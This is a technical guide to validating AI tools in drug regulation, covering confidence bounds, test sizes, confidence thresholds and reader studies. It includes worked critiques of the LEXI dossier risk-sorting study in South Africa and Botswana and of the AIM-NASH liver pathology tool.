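Suppose a team sets a mark of 90% accuracy and the tool classifies 27 of 30 files correctly. The score is exactly 90%, but the files are a sample and a weaker tool may have been lucky. The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution, as the number of heads does when someone tosses a biased coin. For a tool that is truly right 85% of the time, the chances are:

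- 27 correct: 17.0%
- 28 correct: 10.3%
- 29 correct: 4.0%
- 30 correct: 0.8%

Together these come to 32%. Nearly a third of the time, a tool that is below the mark would reach it. The same calculation for other tools gives:

| True accuracy | Chance of at least 27 correct out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12% |
| 85% | 32% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 95% | 94% |

The test is unfair to good tools too, since one that is exactly at the mark fails it 35% of the time.

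A better rule is that the lower confidence bound, rather than the score, must clear the mark. The exact method, named after the statisticians Clopper and Pearson, finds the bound by asking how poor a tool could be and still have a 5% chance of scoring this well. For 27 of 30, the answer is 76%. The team has observed 90% and demonstrated 76%. (This is a one-sided bound, which suits a question about whether the tool is good enough. The usual two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, so its lower limit is a little further down, at 73.5%.)

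The same rule lowers the sorting tool's results. The tool flagged 34 of 40 high-risk files, an observed sensitivity of 85%, but the lower bound is 72.5%. For capsules, it flagged seven of ten high-risk files, and the lower bound is 39%.

Neither of the main drafts requires the lower end of the confidence interval to clear the pass mark. In clause 5.2, PIC/S asks for the test set and its subgroups to be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", but doesn't define "adequate". FDA asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate. A team could follow both drafts and still pass a tool that got 27 of 30 test cases right. An inspector or assessor reading the validation report should look for the lower bound first.

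### How many cases a test needs

The smallest possible test is one in which the tool makes no errors. If its true accuracy were only 90%, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row would be 0.9 to the power *n*. The team needs this chance to be 5% or less:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.9 = 28.4

After 29 correct answers out of 29, the team can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true accuracy is at least 90%. For higher marks, the number rises quickly:

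| To demonstrate | Cases needed with no errors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 99% | 299 |

The number of test cases needed is approximately three divided by the error rate that the pass mark allows, so a 10% error rate requires about 30 cases and a 1% error rate about 300.

A test that allows no errors needs the fewest cases, but good tools will often fail it. A tool that is truly right 95% of the time, well above a 90% pass mark, would get all 29 cases right only 23% of the time. Allowing *k* errors requires more cases. To find how many, the team adds up the chances that a tool with exactly 90% accuracy makes 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *k* errors, then raises the number of cases, *n*, until the total is no more than 5%.

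| Errors allowed | Cases needed to demonstrate 90% | Lowest passing score | Chance that a truly 95% accurate tool passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 100% | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 97.8% | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 96.7% | 41% |
| 5 | 103 | 95.1% | 59% |
| 11 | 179 | 93.9% | about 80% |

The tests in every row are equally unlikely to pass a tool that is below the mark. The larger tests mainly make a good tool less likely to fail by chance. A team that expects 95% accuracy should plan for about 180 cases, and one that can test only 29 should expect to fail even if the tool is good.

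It has to choose the row before the test. If it plans for 29 cases but extends the test to 46 after one error and to 61 after a second, a tool whose true accuracy is exactly 90% gets three chances to pass. Its total chance of passing is about 9% instead of 5%.

These numbers refer only to the cases that the measure counts, which for sensitivity are the high-risk files. To demonstrate 90% sensitivity, the agency needs 29 high-risk files if the tool makes no errors on them. That means drawing about 145 files at random if 20% of applications are high risk, and about 2,900 if 1% are. The need for such large random samples is the main reason to add extra rare cases to a test set.

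The test cases also have to be independent. Thirty applications from one company that reuses the same template may amount to only a few independent tests, because a tool that misreads the template will misread all of them. Running the same file ten times shows whether the tool gives consistent results on that file, but not how it performs on others.

A pass mark of 99% is realistic for vials, since a factory can prepare 299 defective ones, but it may be unachievable for expert judgements. At 30 minutes per reading and two readers per file, labelling 299 high-risk files would take 299 hours, and finding that many in a random sample would require labelling about 1,500 files. An agency with 40 usable files should report what it can conclude from them, have assessors continue to judge every application before seeing the tool's answer, and add those cases to the evidence until the lower confidence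 bound exceeds the pass mark.

### Confidence thresholds

A pass mark determines whether anyone may use the tool. A confidence threshold applies to each case, and a person decides the case instead if the tool's confidence falls below it. The threshold can make a mediocre tool usable by limiting it to the cases it handles well.

Suppose a version of the sorting tool classifies 1,000 applications and attaches a confidence score to each answer. It gets 890 right:

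| Tool's confidence | Files | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 500 | 490 | 98% |
| 80% to just under 95% | 300 | 273 | 91% |
| 60% to just under 80% | 120 | 84 | 70% |
| Below 60% | 80 | 43 | 54% |

The agency can set its threshold at any of these levels. An assessor needs 30 minutes for each file that the tool leaves undecided.

| Threshold | Files sent to people | Hours | Accuracy on the rest | Tool errors left |
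|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 89.0% | 110 |
| 60% | 80 | 40 | 92.1% | 73 |
| 80% | 200 | 100 | 95.4% | 37 |
| 95% | 500 | 250 | 98.0% | 10 |

Each step takes more hours per error removed than the last. The first 40 hours remove 37 errors, or about one an hour. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% takes another 150 hours and removes only 27 more, or one every five to six hours. Whether the extra hours are worthwhile depends on the same cost ratio as before.

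Overall accuracy also depends on how often assessors are right about the files the tool leaves undecided. With the threshold at 80%, the tool makes 37 errors and leaves 200 files undecided. If assessors are right on 90% of those files, they add 20 errors, and overall accuracy is 94.3%. But files that are hard for the tool may also be hard for people. If assessors are right on only 80% of them, overall accuracy drops to 92.3%. The agency should therefore measure its assessors' accuracy on undecided files in particular.

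The pass mark also needs a limit on how many cases the tool may leave undecided. Otherwise a supplier can reach 98% by having the tool answer only the easiest half of the cases. The test plan should also specify how undecided cases count towards sensitivity. If the tool decides 30 of 40 high-risk files and flags 29 of them, its sensitivity is 97% on the files it decided, but it has found only 29 of the 40 without help.

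All of this assumes that the tool is less confident when it is wrong, which the team has to test. ISPE suggests the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Three invented tools each classify 100 files and get 90 right:

| | Stated confidence | Brier score | Errors left with a threshold of 80% |
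|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 90% on every file | 0.090 | 10 |
| Tool B | 99% on every file | 0.098 | 10 |
| Tool C | 98% on 80 files (78 right), 60% on 20 files (12 right) | 0.068 | 2 |

Tool B is overconfident. Tool A is well calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right, but that confidence never varies, so it can't help a team choose which files to send to a person. Only tool C's confidence separates its doubtful answers from its good ones. Checking calibration alone would miss the difference between A and C, so the team should also count the errors among answers above the confidence threshold.

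A team should also check the model's confidence scores by subgroup, because a model can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data. PIC/S wants the system to log a confidence score for each answer during testing where applicable (draft Annex 22, clause 9.1), which gives the team the data for this check. FDA wants sponsors to explain how they estimated the confidence of a model's predictions.

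A language model generates text by choosing likely next words or parts of words, and a developer may offer the probability of those choices as a confidence score. Drapeau points out that this probability does not estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and that a model can produce fluent, high-probability text that is entirely wrong. The score may still correlate with correctness on some tasks, such as choosing between "high risk" and "low risk". But the agency can't assume that it does, and a correlation found on one task doesn't carry over to another.

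The team should choose the threshold on development data and then confirm it on the locked test set. If the team tries 20 thresholds on the test set and keeps the best, part of the apparent gain will be due to luck.

### Keeping the mark fixed

Suppose a team intends to require 90%, the tool scores 88.5%, and the final report gives the criterion as 85%. Lowering the mark may have seemed reasonable, since the tool was clearly useful and 90% was only a round number, but passing a mark that was lowered to fit the score is no evidence that the tool is accurate enough. PIC/S guards against this in clause 4.2 by requiring approval of the criteria before acceptance testing. ISPE recommended deleting that sentence as too prescriptive, although its suggested text still calls for a full plan before the test phase. The sentence is worth keeping because an inspector can check a dated approval.

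Even when the pass mark is fixed, a tool that falls short of it can pass by luck if the supplier makes enough attempts. Suppose a supplier submits five versions of a tool, each correct 85% of the time, and the agency tests each version on 30 new files and requires 27 correct answers to pass. The chance that at least one version passes is 86%. Reusing the same 30 files would reduce the role of luck, but it would let developers fit the tool to those files.

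The best remedy is to use a fresh test set for each formal attempt and to limit the number of attempts. A team that expects to make up to five attempts can also require 99% confidence each time instead of 95%. For a 90% pass mark, the smallest test that a tool can pass by making no errors then grows from 29 cases to 44. The chance that a tool whose true accuracy is at or below the mark passes any of the five attempts stays under 5%.

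If the tool fails, the team still has options. Clause 7.3 of draft Annex 22 calls for investigating and justifying any failure to meet the criteria. Clause 9.8 of the PIC/S draft of Annex 11 would allow conditional approval of a system that misses some criteria if a documented assessment shows that the shortcomings will not affect product quality, patient safety or data integrity. The validation report must state the condition, and the company must follow up the outstanding work. If a tool fails only on capsules, an agency following the same approach could start with tablets and have the software refuse to process capsule applications until the tool meets the minimum score in a new test on new files.

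## Worked example: sorting generic-medicine applications by risk in South Africa and Botswana

The examples so far used an invented sorting tool. LEXI is a real one, tested by South Africa's medicines regulator, that sorts applications for generic medicines into high and low risk. Danks and colleagues published its validation in May 2026 as a proof of concept and reported that it met the standard of at least 90% accuracy. They did several difficult things properly, but their results don't show that LEXI is that accurate.

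### The backlog and the manual score

The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) replaced an older council in 2018 and inherited about 16,000 unfinished applications. *Regulatory registration timelines of generic medicines in South Africa* (Moeti, Litedu and Joubert, 2023) reports a median approval time of 2,092 days for a sample of 325 generic medicines that the council approved between 2011 and 2017.

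Much of the information in a generic dossier, the file a company submits, is already familiar to regulators, so SAHPRA tried a lighter review for low-risk products. Moeti (2023) set out to define the risk criteria in *The implementation of a risk based assessment approach*. Before the main assessment, an expert scores each quality attribute from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk), and an earlier review by a trusted agency lowers the score. High-risk products then get a full manual review and the others a smaller one, according to *Leveraging LLMs, and how it can be used to Streamline Regulatory Submissions*, a set of slides by Kruger, who co-founded the company that built LEXI. If LEXI wrongly classifies a dossier as low risk, an assessor will therefore still see it but will probably read less of it.

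SAHPRA piloted the lighter review on 63 applications in 2021 and 159 in 2022. In the first pilot, the unit responsible finished its assessments in a median of 68 days, excluding a median wait of 431 days for an available evaluator. The median time from resubmission to approval was 511 days, compared with 591 in the regulator's ordinary backlog process. Most of that time was spent in the queue, so faster scoring would help mainly by freeing assessors to start on the next file.

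### How LEXI scores a dossier

Scigenix, a South African software company, built LEXI over 18 months with help from the two assessors who had led the pilots. LEXI uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. This model is small enough to run on a regulator's own computers, so the regulator doesn't have to send confidential dossiers to an outside supplier.

Kruger puts a typical application at more than 1,000 documents. LEXI handles this volume with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches the documents for relevant passages and the model then answers from those passages. It treats each risk criterion separately:

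1. The software converts the dossier to text, including scanned pages, and finds the relevant sections by their regulatory codes.
2. It looks for technical terms in those sections and extracts about 100 to 300 characters around each one, or more where necessary.
3. It selects the two passages closest in meaning to the question and adds data from outside sources, such as the World Health Organization's list of prequalified medicines.
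4. The model follows written instructions for that criterion and produces a score, an explanation and a reference to the source document.

The references make LEXI's answers easy to check, but they don't show whether the search missed an important passage. Danks and colleagues don't report how often the search found the right passage.

### The first version and the rework

The developers had 210 dossiers from the pilots. They randomly assigned 157 to development and kept 53 for an internal test, in which LEXI was right on 81% of criteria and 80% of dossiers. (No whole number of dossiers out of 53 rounds to 80%, because 42 is 79% and 43 is 81%, so the second figure may come from a slightly different set.)

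Some of LEXI's errors were arithmetical. It miscalculated the load, or concentration, of the active ingredient, which also led to wrong scores for the therapeutic index, a measure of how close the effective dose is to a harmful one. Danks and colleagues attribute this to language models in general, but Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, so its errors don't show how well current models do arithmetic. They recommend doing such calculations in separate code, which makes sense with any model because code is easy to verify. In the later external test, LEXI made no errors on load.

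Other problems arose because assessors interpreted some criteria differently and skipped questions they considered irrelevant, especially in the two criteria on active-ingredient and finished-product specifications. The team logged 20 tests for correction, revised LEXI, standardised the assessors' feedback and dropped those two criteria from the final test.

Dropping two of the 17 criteria may have been right, since an unclear criterion has no reliable correct answer. But it also made the final test easier, which may explain part of LEXI's rise in accuracy from 81% to 97% (872 of 900 criterion scores).

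### The external test

The final test used 30 South African dossiers from outside the backlog project and 30 from the Botswana Medicines Regulatory Authority. Two experienced SAHPRA assessors independently scored each South African dossier without seeing LEXI's output. When they disagreed, they reviewed the evidence together and agreed on a final classification. The developer's staff did not help set the reference answers or the pass mark, and the text that LEXI searched contained no assessors' conclusions. These safeguards are stronger than those in many published tests of such tools.

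Danks and colleagues report these results:

| | South Africa | Botswana | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk dossiers flagged | 11 of 11 | 20 of 21 | 31 of 32 (96.9%) |
| Low-risk dossiers left unflagged | 16 of 19 | 8 of 9 | 24 of 28 (85.7%) |
| All dossiers classified correctly | 27 of 30 (90.0%) | 28 of 30 (93.3%) | 55 of 60 (91.7%) |
| 95% interval for accuracy | 73.5% to 97.9% | 77.9% to 99.2% | 81.6% to 97.2% |

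LEXI scored eight of the 15 remaining criteria perfectly and three others at 96.7% or better. The other four account for 24 of its 28 errors. The published percentages imply this split between the countries:

| Criterion | Accuracy | Errors in South Africa | Errors in Botswana | High risk scored as low | Low risk scored as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the drug dissolves and crosses the gut wall | 86.7% | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
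| Complexity of manufacture | 90.0% | 3 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Evidence that the generic behaves like the original in the body | 91.7% | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Type of dosage form | 91.7% | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Danks and colleagues conclude that LEXI was largely robust to the change of regulator, because its results on most criteria differed by no more than five percentage points. The error counts are less reassuring, as LEXI made 19 or 20 errors across all 15 criteria on the Botswana dossiers and only eight or nine on the South African ones. It still classified more of the Botswana dossiers correctly, probably because 21 of the 30 were high risk. A dossier with several serious risks will usually stay in the high-risk class even if LEXI misses one of them.

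LEXI is also meant to direct assessors to the parts of a dossier that need attention. It rated only one high-risk dossier as low risk, but rated a high-risk criterion as low risk at least ten times. In those cases, an assessor who relied on its summary might have focused on the wrong section of a correctly flagged dossier.

### What 55 correct answers out of 60 demonstrate

The observed accuracy of 91.7% (five errors in 60) is above the 90% pass mark, but its one-sided 95% lower confidence bound is only 83%. A tool with a true accuracy of 85% would do at least this well about 10% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would do so 44% of the time.

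To demonstrate 90%, LEXI could have made at most one error in 60. A tool whose true accuracy is exactly 90% has these chances:

- no errors: 0.2%
- at most one error: 1.4%
- at most two errors: 5.3%

The last figure is just over the usual 5% limit, so even 58 correct answers would have fallen slightly short. The evidence from the South African dossiers alone is weaker, because 27 correct out of 30 only supports an accuracy of at least 76%.

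Sensitivity, which matters more for safety, looks better. LEXI flagged 31 of 32 high-risk dossiers, with a lower confidence bound of 86%. To demonstrate 90% sensitivity with one miss, the test would have needed 46 high-risk dossiers. LEXI's true accuracy may well be above 90%, but the test was too small to show it. Danks and colleagues say they chose 30 dossiers per site because expert review takes so much work. They also report exact confidence intervals, so readers can see the uncertainty.

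The study doesn't report kappa, but it can be calculated from the counts. LEXI flagged 35 of the 60 dossiers as high risk and the assessors classified 32 as high risk, so expected chance agreement is (35 × 32 + 25 × 28) ÷ 60² = 0.506. Observed agreement was 0.917, so kappa is (0.917 − 0.506) ÷ (1 − 0.506) = 0.83, with a rough 95% interval from 0.69 to 0.97. Whether 0.83 is good depends on how well a single assessor agrees with the same reference, which the study doesn't report.

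### False alarms and the mix of dossiers

Danks and colleagues give a false-positive rate of 7% and a false-negative rate of 2%. They divided the errors by all 60 dossiers, but a false-positive rate is normally a share of the low-risk cases and a false-negative rate a share of the high-risk ones. Calculated that way, the rates are:

| | Published | Usual calculation |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, both countries | 7% (4 of 60) | 14% (4 of 28) |
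| False negatives, both countries | 2% (1 of 60) | 3% (1 of 32) |
| False positives, South Africa | 10% (3 of 30) | 16% (3 of 19) |
| False positives, Botswana | 3% (1 of 30) | 11% (1 of 9) |

The published specificity of 85.7% is correct and implies a false-positive rate of 14%. But a manager who sees only the 7% figure will expect half as many false alarms as LEXI would produce.

The difference grows when high-risk dossiers are less common. They made up 53% of the test set, 37% in South Africa and 70% in Botswana, and Danks and colleagues don't explain how either regulator selected its dossiers. Suppose another regulator receives 1,000 applications, of which 10% are high risk, and LEXI performs at the same rates:

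- Of the 100 high-risk dossiers, LEXI flags 97 and misses three.
- Of the 900 low-risk dossiers, it wrongly flags 129 and leaves 771 alone.

Only 97 of the 226 flags (43%) are correct, compared with 31 of 35 (89%) in the test. Overall accuracy is 87%, so the tool would now fall short of a 90% accuracy threshold even though it has not become any worse. The 43% is also uncertain because the published interval for specificity runs from 67.3% to 96.0%. The share of correct flags would be about 25% at the low end of that interval and 73% at the high end.

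LEXI could still be useful to that regulator. It would send 226 dossiers to full review instead of 1,000, and the main drawback of a false alarm is a full review that the dossier might have received anyway. The three misses deserve more attention, and there would be 14 at the lower bound for sensitivity.

### Agreement, repeatability and time

The two South African assessors independently classified 30 dossiers before discussing them, so the team could have calculated how often the two agreed, but Danks and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't. There is reason to expect disagreement, because Moeti and colleagues found that different reviewers in SAHPRA's earlier backlog process sent companies different queries about similar products.

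It is also unclear how independent the reference scores were of the people who built LEXI. Two SAHPRA assessors helped to develop the tool and two scored the South African test dossiers, but the study doesn't establish whether they were the same people. Danks and colleagues particularly thank Moeti and Litedu, who wrote about the pilots, for their work as expert assessors. If the same assessors did both jobs, LEXI may reflect their interpretation of the criteria, and hiding its output from them wouldn't remove that advantage. The study also describes independent scoring only for the South African dossiers, so it isn't clear who scored those from Botswana or under what conditions.

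Nobody formally tested whether LEXI gives the same answer when it processes the same dossier twice. A language model's output can vary between runs, and LEXI also reads outside databases live, so a changed web page or an expired certificate could alter a score. A regulator that wants to reconstruct a decision a year later would need a saved copy of the data LEXI used.

The study also didn't measure how assessors perform when they can see LEXI's output. The results describe LEXI's own classifications, although Danks and colleagues intend it to support assessors, who would make the final decision. Assessors might correct its errors or accept them.

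The reported 91% time saving is also uncertain. It compares about 1.5 hours with LEXI to an estimated 16 hours for manual scoring, which may be too high. In the pilots, evaluators apparently received two or three applications a week and returned complete assessment reports in a median of five days. That leaves roughly two working days, or 16 hours, for each full assessment, and it would be surprising if a preliminary risk score took as long. Even if the estimate is right, the saving would fall to 66% if assessors spent four hours checking LEXI's work.

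### The timing of the pass mark and the changes in Botswana

According to Danks and colleagues, the validation's outcome "established" 90% accuracy as the pass mark. This could mean that LEXI met a mark the regulators had already set, or that the team chose the mark after seeing the results. The timing matters because the South African score was exactly 90.0%, and one more error would have lowered it to 86.7%. There's no evidence that anyone changed the mark to fit the results, but a dated approval would show when it was set.

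The Botswana test raises a different problem, because Scigenix, the developer, changed LEXI during the test. Botswana doesn't yet use the standard electronic format that SAHPRA requires, and its applicants name files as they like. The "Quality Overall Summary", for example, appeared under 11 non-standard names across the 30 dossiers. LEXI also failed to handle one module of the dossiers properly. Scigenix adapted the software to Botswana's file names and format, and recorded the changes as a deviation from the plan.

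Fixing this was reasonable, and documenting the changes was good practice. The changes helped LEXI find documents and probably didn't affect how it judged them. But the study describes only one set of 30 Botswana dossiers, so the score of 28 apparently includes the files that prompted the changes. It therefore doesn't measure how LEXI would handle the next applicant, who may use yet another name. Danks and colleagues don't report the score before the changes or a repeat of the South African test afterwards, so the total of 55 out of 60 seems to combine results from two slightly different versions of LEXI.

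They acknowledge many of the other limits. They recommend further independent, blinded tests with more assessors, and note that judging the tool by overall accuracy ignores the greater harm of missing a high-risk dossier. They also disclose that the Gates Foundation funded the developer and that three of the eleven authors worked for it. Those three took part in the formal analysis, which is a good reason for someone else to analyse the next test.

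### A test that would settle the open points

After the developer has frozen LEXI, the next test could take new applications in order of arrival, half from each regulator. Roughly 200 dossiers should be enough if about half are high risk, as in the published test, but the test would need about 310 if only a third are. The regulators would approve the following plan, including its pass marks, before the first dossier arrives.

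| Open point | What the team does | Result to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Which version is under test | Freezes the software and saves a dated copy of all outside data | One version for every dossier; a file that LEXI can't find counts as a failure |
| Missed high-risk dossiers | Scores the first 103 high-risk dossiers | At most 5 misses, which demonstrates 90% sensitivity |
| False alarms | Scores the first 100 low-risk dossiers | At most 17, which demonstrates 75% specificity |
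| Agreement between assessors | Has two assessors who did not help to build LEXI score every dossier blind, with a third to settle differences | Kappa between the assessors, to within about 0.08 if they agree on 90% of 200 dossiers |
| Repeatability | Runs 200 dossiers three times on the same saved data | No changes of class, which would put the true share of dossiers that change below 1.5% |
| Assessors working with LEXI | Gives new assessors 100 dossiers with LEXI's output, including all its errors | Errors corrected, correct answers overturned, and hours spent |

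The specificity threshold is lower because a false alarm does less harm than a miss. If LEXI's true rates match the published ones, it has about a three-in-four chance of meeting both thresholds. The team should also count the high-risk criteria that LEXI scores as low, even in dossiers it classifies correctly.

Two assessors who each took 16 hours per dossier would need 6,400 hours in total to score 200 dossiers. That is a lot of work for regulators with a backlog, but if LEXI really saves 14.5 hours per dossier, they would recover the time after about 440 applications. SAHPRA received about 1,250 a year around 2019, so this would take four or five months. The result hardly changes if manual scoring takes only eight hours. The test would then take 3,200 hours and LEXI would save 6.5 hours per dossier, so the regulators would recover the time after about 490 applications.

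The last row of the table would still be the least certain. At its published error rate, LEXI would misclassify about 17 of 200 dossiers. If the new assessors corrected 12 of those 17, the 95% interval for the share of errors they correct would run from 44% to 90%.

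## Testing the expert and the tool together

A regulator can't tell from LEXI's accuracy how accurate its assessors will be when they use LEXI. The assessors may correct some of the tool's errors, but they may also overturn correct answers.

### The combined error rate

Three numbers determine how often the final decision is wrong: the tool's accuracy (*a*), the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects (*d*), and the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns (*w*).

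1. The tool is wrong on a share 1 − a of cases. The reviewer corrects a share d of those, which leaves (1 − a)(1 − d).
2. The tool is right on a share a of cases. The reviewer spoils a share w of those, which adds a·w.

final error rate = (1 − a)(1 − d) + a·w

Suppose a tool is 92% accurate, and the reviewer catches half its errors and overturns 2% of its correct answers. Out of 1,000 cases, the tool gets 80 wrong and the reviewer misses 40 of them. The reviewer also wrongly overturns about 18 of the 920 correct answers, so the final error rate is 5.8%. If the same expert errs on 5% of cases unaided, using the tool has made the decisions worse. To match the expert's unaided error rate, the reviewer would have to catch 61% of the tool's errors.

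On yes-or-no decisions, an expert who is right 95% of the time and ignores the tool will catch 95% of the tool's errors but also overturn 5% of its correct answers. The formula then gives a 5% error rate whatever the tool's accuracy. The tool can improve decisions only if the expert sometimes defers to it, but deferring also lets some of its errors through. An expert's accuracy when working alone therefore doesn't show how many of the tool's errors the expert will catch when using it.

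| Tool accuracy | Errors caught | Correct answers overturned | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 50% | 2% | 5.8% |
| 92% | 50% | 0% | 4.0% |
| 92% | 75% | 2% | 3.8% |
| 97% | 50% | 2% | 3.4% |
| 97% | 20% | 2% | 4.3% |

In the last two rows, the expert does better with the tool than without it, but the tool alone would have an error rate of only 3.0%. A reviewer improves on the tool's own results only by correcting more answers than they spoil, which requires (1 − a)d to be larger than a·w. If the tool is 97% accurate and the reviewer overturns 2% of its correct answers, the reviewer has to catch about 65% of its errors.

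When one kind of error is worse than another, the team should apply the formula to each kind separately. For missed high-risk files, *a* is the tool's sensitivity, and for false alarms, it is the tool's specificity.

### Designing a reader study

To measure these numbers, a team needs experts who judge the same cases with and without the tool. Suppose six assessors are available for 200 files. The team splits the files at random into sets A and B and the assessors into two groups:

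| | First session | Second session, four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors 1 to 3 | A with the tool, B without | A without, B with |
| Assessors 4 to 6 | A without, B with | A with, B without |

Each part of this design rules out a different explanation for a change in accuracy:

| Part of the design | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Several readers | One unusually good, poor or trusting reader |
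| The same cases in both conditions | Easier cases in one condition |
| The same readers in both conditions | Better readers in one condition |
| Random order | Practice, fatigue and changes over time |
| A gap between readings | Memory of the earlier answer |
| A separate expert panel as reference | Readers marking their own work, or a reference influenced by the tool |

The assisted condition has to match the tool's context of use. A cheaper design asks each assessor for an answer, shows the tool's output and then asks for a final answer. This suits a tool that assessors will consult only after making their own judgement. It provides little evidence about a tool whose output is on the screen from the start, because assessors in the test read the whole file before they see the output.

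The unaided readings also show what the tool's wrong answers do to an expert who would otherwise have been right. Suppose one assessor has these results:

| | Right without the tool | Right with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 16 files the tool got wrong | 13 | 8 |
| 184 files the tool got right | 177 | 180 |
| All 200 | 190 | 188 |

The overall difference is two files, which looks like chance. It combines a gain of three on the files where the tool was right with a loss of five where it was wrong. A better screen layout or a rule about what to read first might prevent some of those losses, but a team that reported only the totals wouldn't know to look for them.

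Sixteen tool errors are too few to estimate *d* precisely. If an assessor corrects eight, the 95% interval runs from 25% to 75%. Six assessors would give 96 readings of those files, but still only 16 different errors. The team can add more cases that the tool got wrong, then calculate the final error rate by using the tool's normal accuracy in the formula. But too many added errors may make assessors more suspicious than they would be at work, which would exaggerate *d*.

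### Readers and cases as two sources of chance

Six assessors who read 200 files produce 1,200 pairs of readings, but these aren't 1,200 independent pieces of evidence. A trusting assessor may follow the tool on every file, and a confusing file may mislead every assessor. The variance of the average gain therefore has three parts, where R is the number of readers and C the number of cases:

variance = (variance between readers ÷ R) + (variance between cases ÷ C) + (remaining variance ÷ (R × C))

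Suppose 6 readers each review the same 200 cases with and without the tool, and accuracy is 4 percentage points higher with it. The standard deviation of the gain is 3 points between readers, 25 between cases and 30 for the remaining variation. The variance of the average gain is 9 ÷ 6 + 625 ÷ 200 + 900 ÷ 1,200 = 5.4, so the standard error is 2.3 points and the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 8.5. An analyst who treated the 1,200 reader-case pairs as independent would get a standard error of 1.1 and an interval from 1.8 to 6.2, and would wrongly report a clear benefit.

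| Readers | Cases | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 200 | 2.3 points |
| 6 | 2,000 | 1.4 points |
| 24 | 200 | 1.9 points |
| 24 | 800 | 1.1 points |

With six readers, no number of cases would bring the standard error below 1.2 points.

A statistician can fit a model that treats both readers and cases as random samples, or use a bootstrap. In the bootstrap, a computer draws six readers and 200 cases at random from those in the study, allowing repeats, and recalculates the gain. After 2,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. If the computer redraws only the cases, the interval applies to these six readers on new cases, but not to the agency's other assessors.

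### Why liver trials use panels of pathologists

The largest published test of this kind in drug regulation evaluated AIM-MASH, the biopsy tool from the section on pass marks. Regulators mostly use its older name, AIM-NASH, from before specialists renamed the disease.

A MASH trial compares biopsies from before and after treatment. Pathologists score fat (steatosis) from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3 and ballooning from 0 to 2, and they stage scarring (fibrosis) from 0 to 4. A one-point difference can change whether a patient counts as having responded to the drug. One common endpoint is an improvement of one fibrosis stage. Another is "resolution", which requires a ballooning score of 0 and an inflammation score of 0 or 1.

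Experts often differ by a point when scoring the same biopsy. In *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool*, pairs of unassisted pathologists gave the same score on 70% of biopsies for fat, 62% for fibrosis, 56% for ballooning and 45% for inflammation. Random differences like these make it harder to tell a drug's effect from placebo, so a trial needs more patients and may still miss a real effect.

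Sponsors therefore turned to panels, in which typically two central pathologists score each biopsy and a third settles any disagreement. Panels are slow and expensive, and they also disagree with each other. EMA cites a comparison by Sanyal and colleagues in which two panels of three scored the same 100 biopsies. Agreement between the panels, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.83 for fat, 0.71 for fibrosis, 0.51 for ballooning and 0.46 for inflammation.

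### What AIM-NASH does and what the pathologist may change

PathAI, the developer, trained AIM-NASH in two stages. Pathologists first marked features such as fat and scar tissue on more than 6,000 images for each of two stains, and neural networks learned to label every pixel. EMA's opinion reports 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists, although its news page gives the number of pathologists as 59. A second set of networks then learned to convert the labelled images into scores, using slides that ten pathologists had scored. These networks estimated how far each of the ten tended to score high or low, and they leave out those tendencies when scoring a new biopsy. This method cannot remove habits that all ten share.

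In a trial, the pathologist checks the sample's quality, looks for signs of other diseases, and then accepts or rejects each of the tool's four scores. In the workflow that PathAI tested, the pathologist can reject a score only if it is wrong by at least two points. The pathologist can record a one-point disagreement, but the tool's score stands. After a rejection, a second pathologist reviews the disputed score, and the two confer if they still disagree.

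This rule gives the pathologist less power to reject scores than "accept or reject" suggests. Ballooning has only three grades, so a pathologist can never reject a ballooning score of 1. If the tool gives 0 and the pathologist sees 1, the tool's 0 stands and may count towards resolution. In the formula, both *d* and *w* are zero for every one-point disagreement.

PathAI chose the rule to keep individual pathologists' habits out of the scores. The rule makes sense if pathologists' one-point changes would make more scores wrong than they corrected, and a study can test whether they would.

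### The validation studies

PathAI ran several studies before and alongside the main one:

| What PathAI tested | Readers and cases | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on a screen instead of through a microscope | 3 pathologists, 159 cases, both ways | Agreement with the reference at most 0.05 lower | Difference of −0.001 (95% interval −0.027 to 0.026) |
| AIM-NASH alone | 607 samples, at least 3 unassisted pathologists for comparison | Weighted kappa at most 0.1 lower | Passed on all four features; clearly better on ballooning |
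| Repeat scans on one scanner | About 150 cases, 3 days | More than 85% identical scores | 93% to 96%; passed |
| Scans at three laboratories | About 150 cases | More than 85% identical scores | 85% to 91%; only ballooning clearly passed |
| Coloured overlays that mark each feature | 3 pathologists, 160 image areas per feature | Success rate clearly above 85% | Missed the criterion for detecting ballooning |

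In the screen study, the same readers assessed the same cases on screen and under the microscope, two weeks apart, with a separate panel as reference. However, everyone used the screen first, so any practice effect would have favoured the microscope. The laboratory results matter for trials that scan slides in several places, because AIM-NASH gives identical scores when it processes the same image again, but a new scan of the same slide can change the score.

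The main study tested pathologists with the tool on 1,481 biopsies from trials of three drugs. Eight pathologists scored the biopsies unassisted, with at least three readings per biopsy. Each biopsy also received one assisted score from a group of six pathologists that overlapped with the eight. An independent group of five set the reference scores, working as two pairs with a shared tiebreaker who didn't see the pair's scores. For each feature, the weighted kappa for agreement with the reference could be at most 0.1 lower for assisted readings than for unassisted ones. The weights used simple rather than squared distances between scores.

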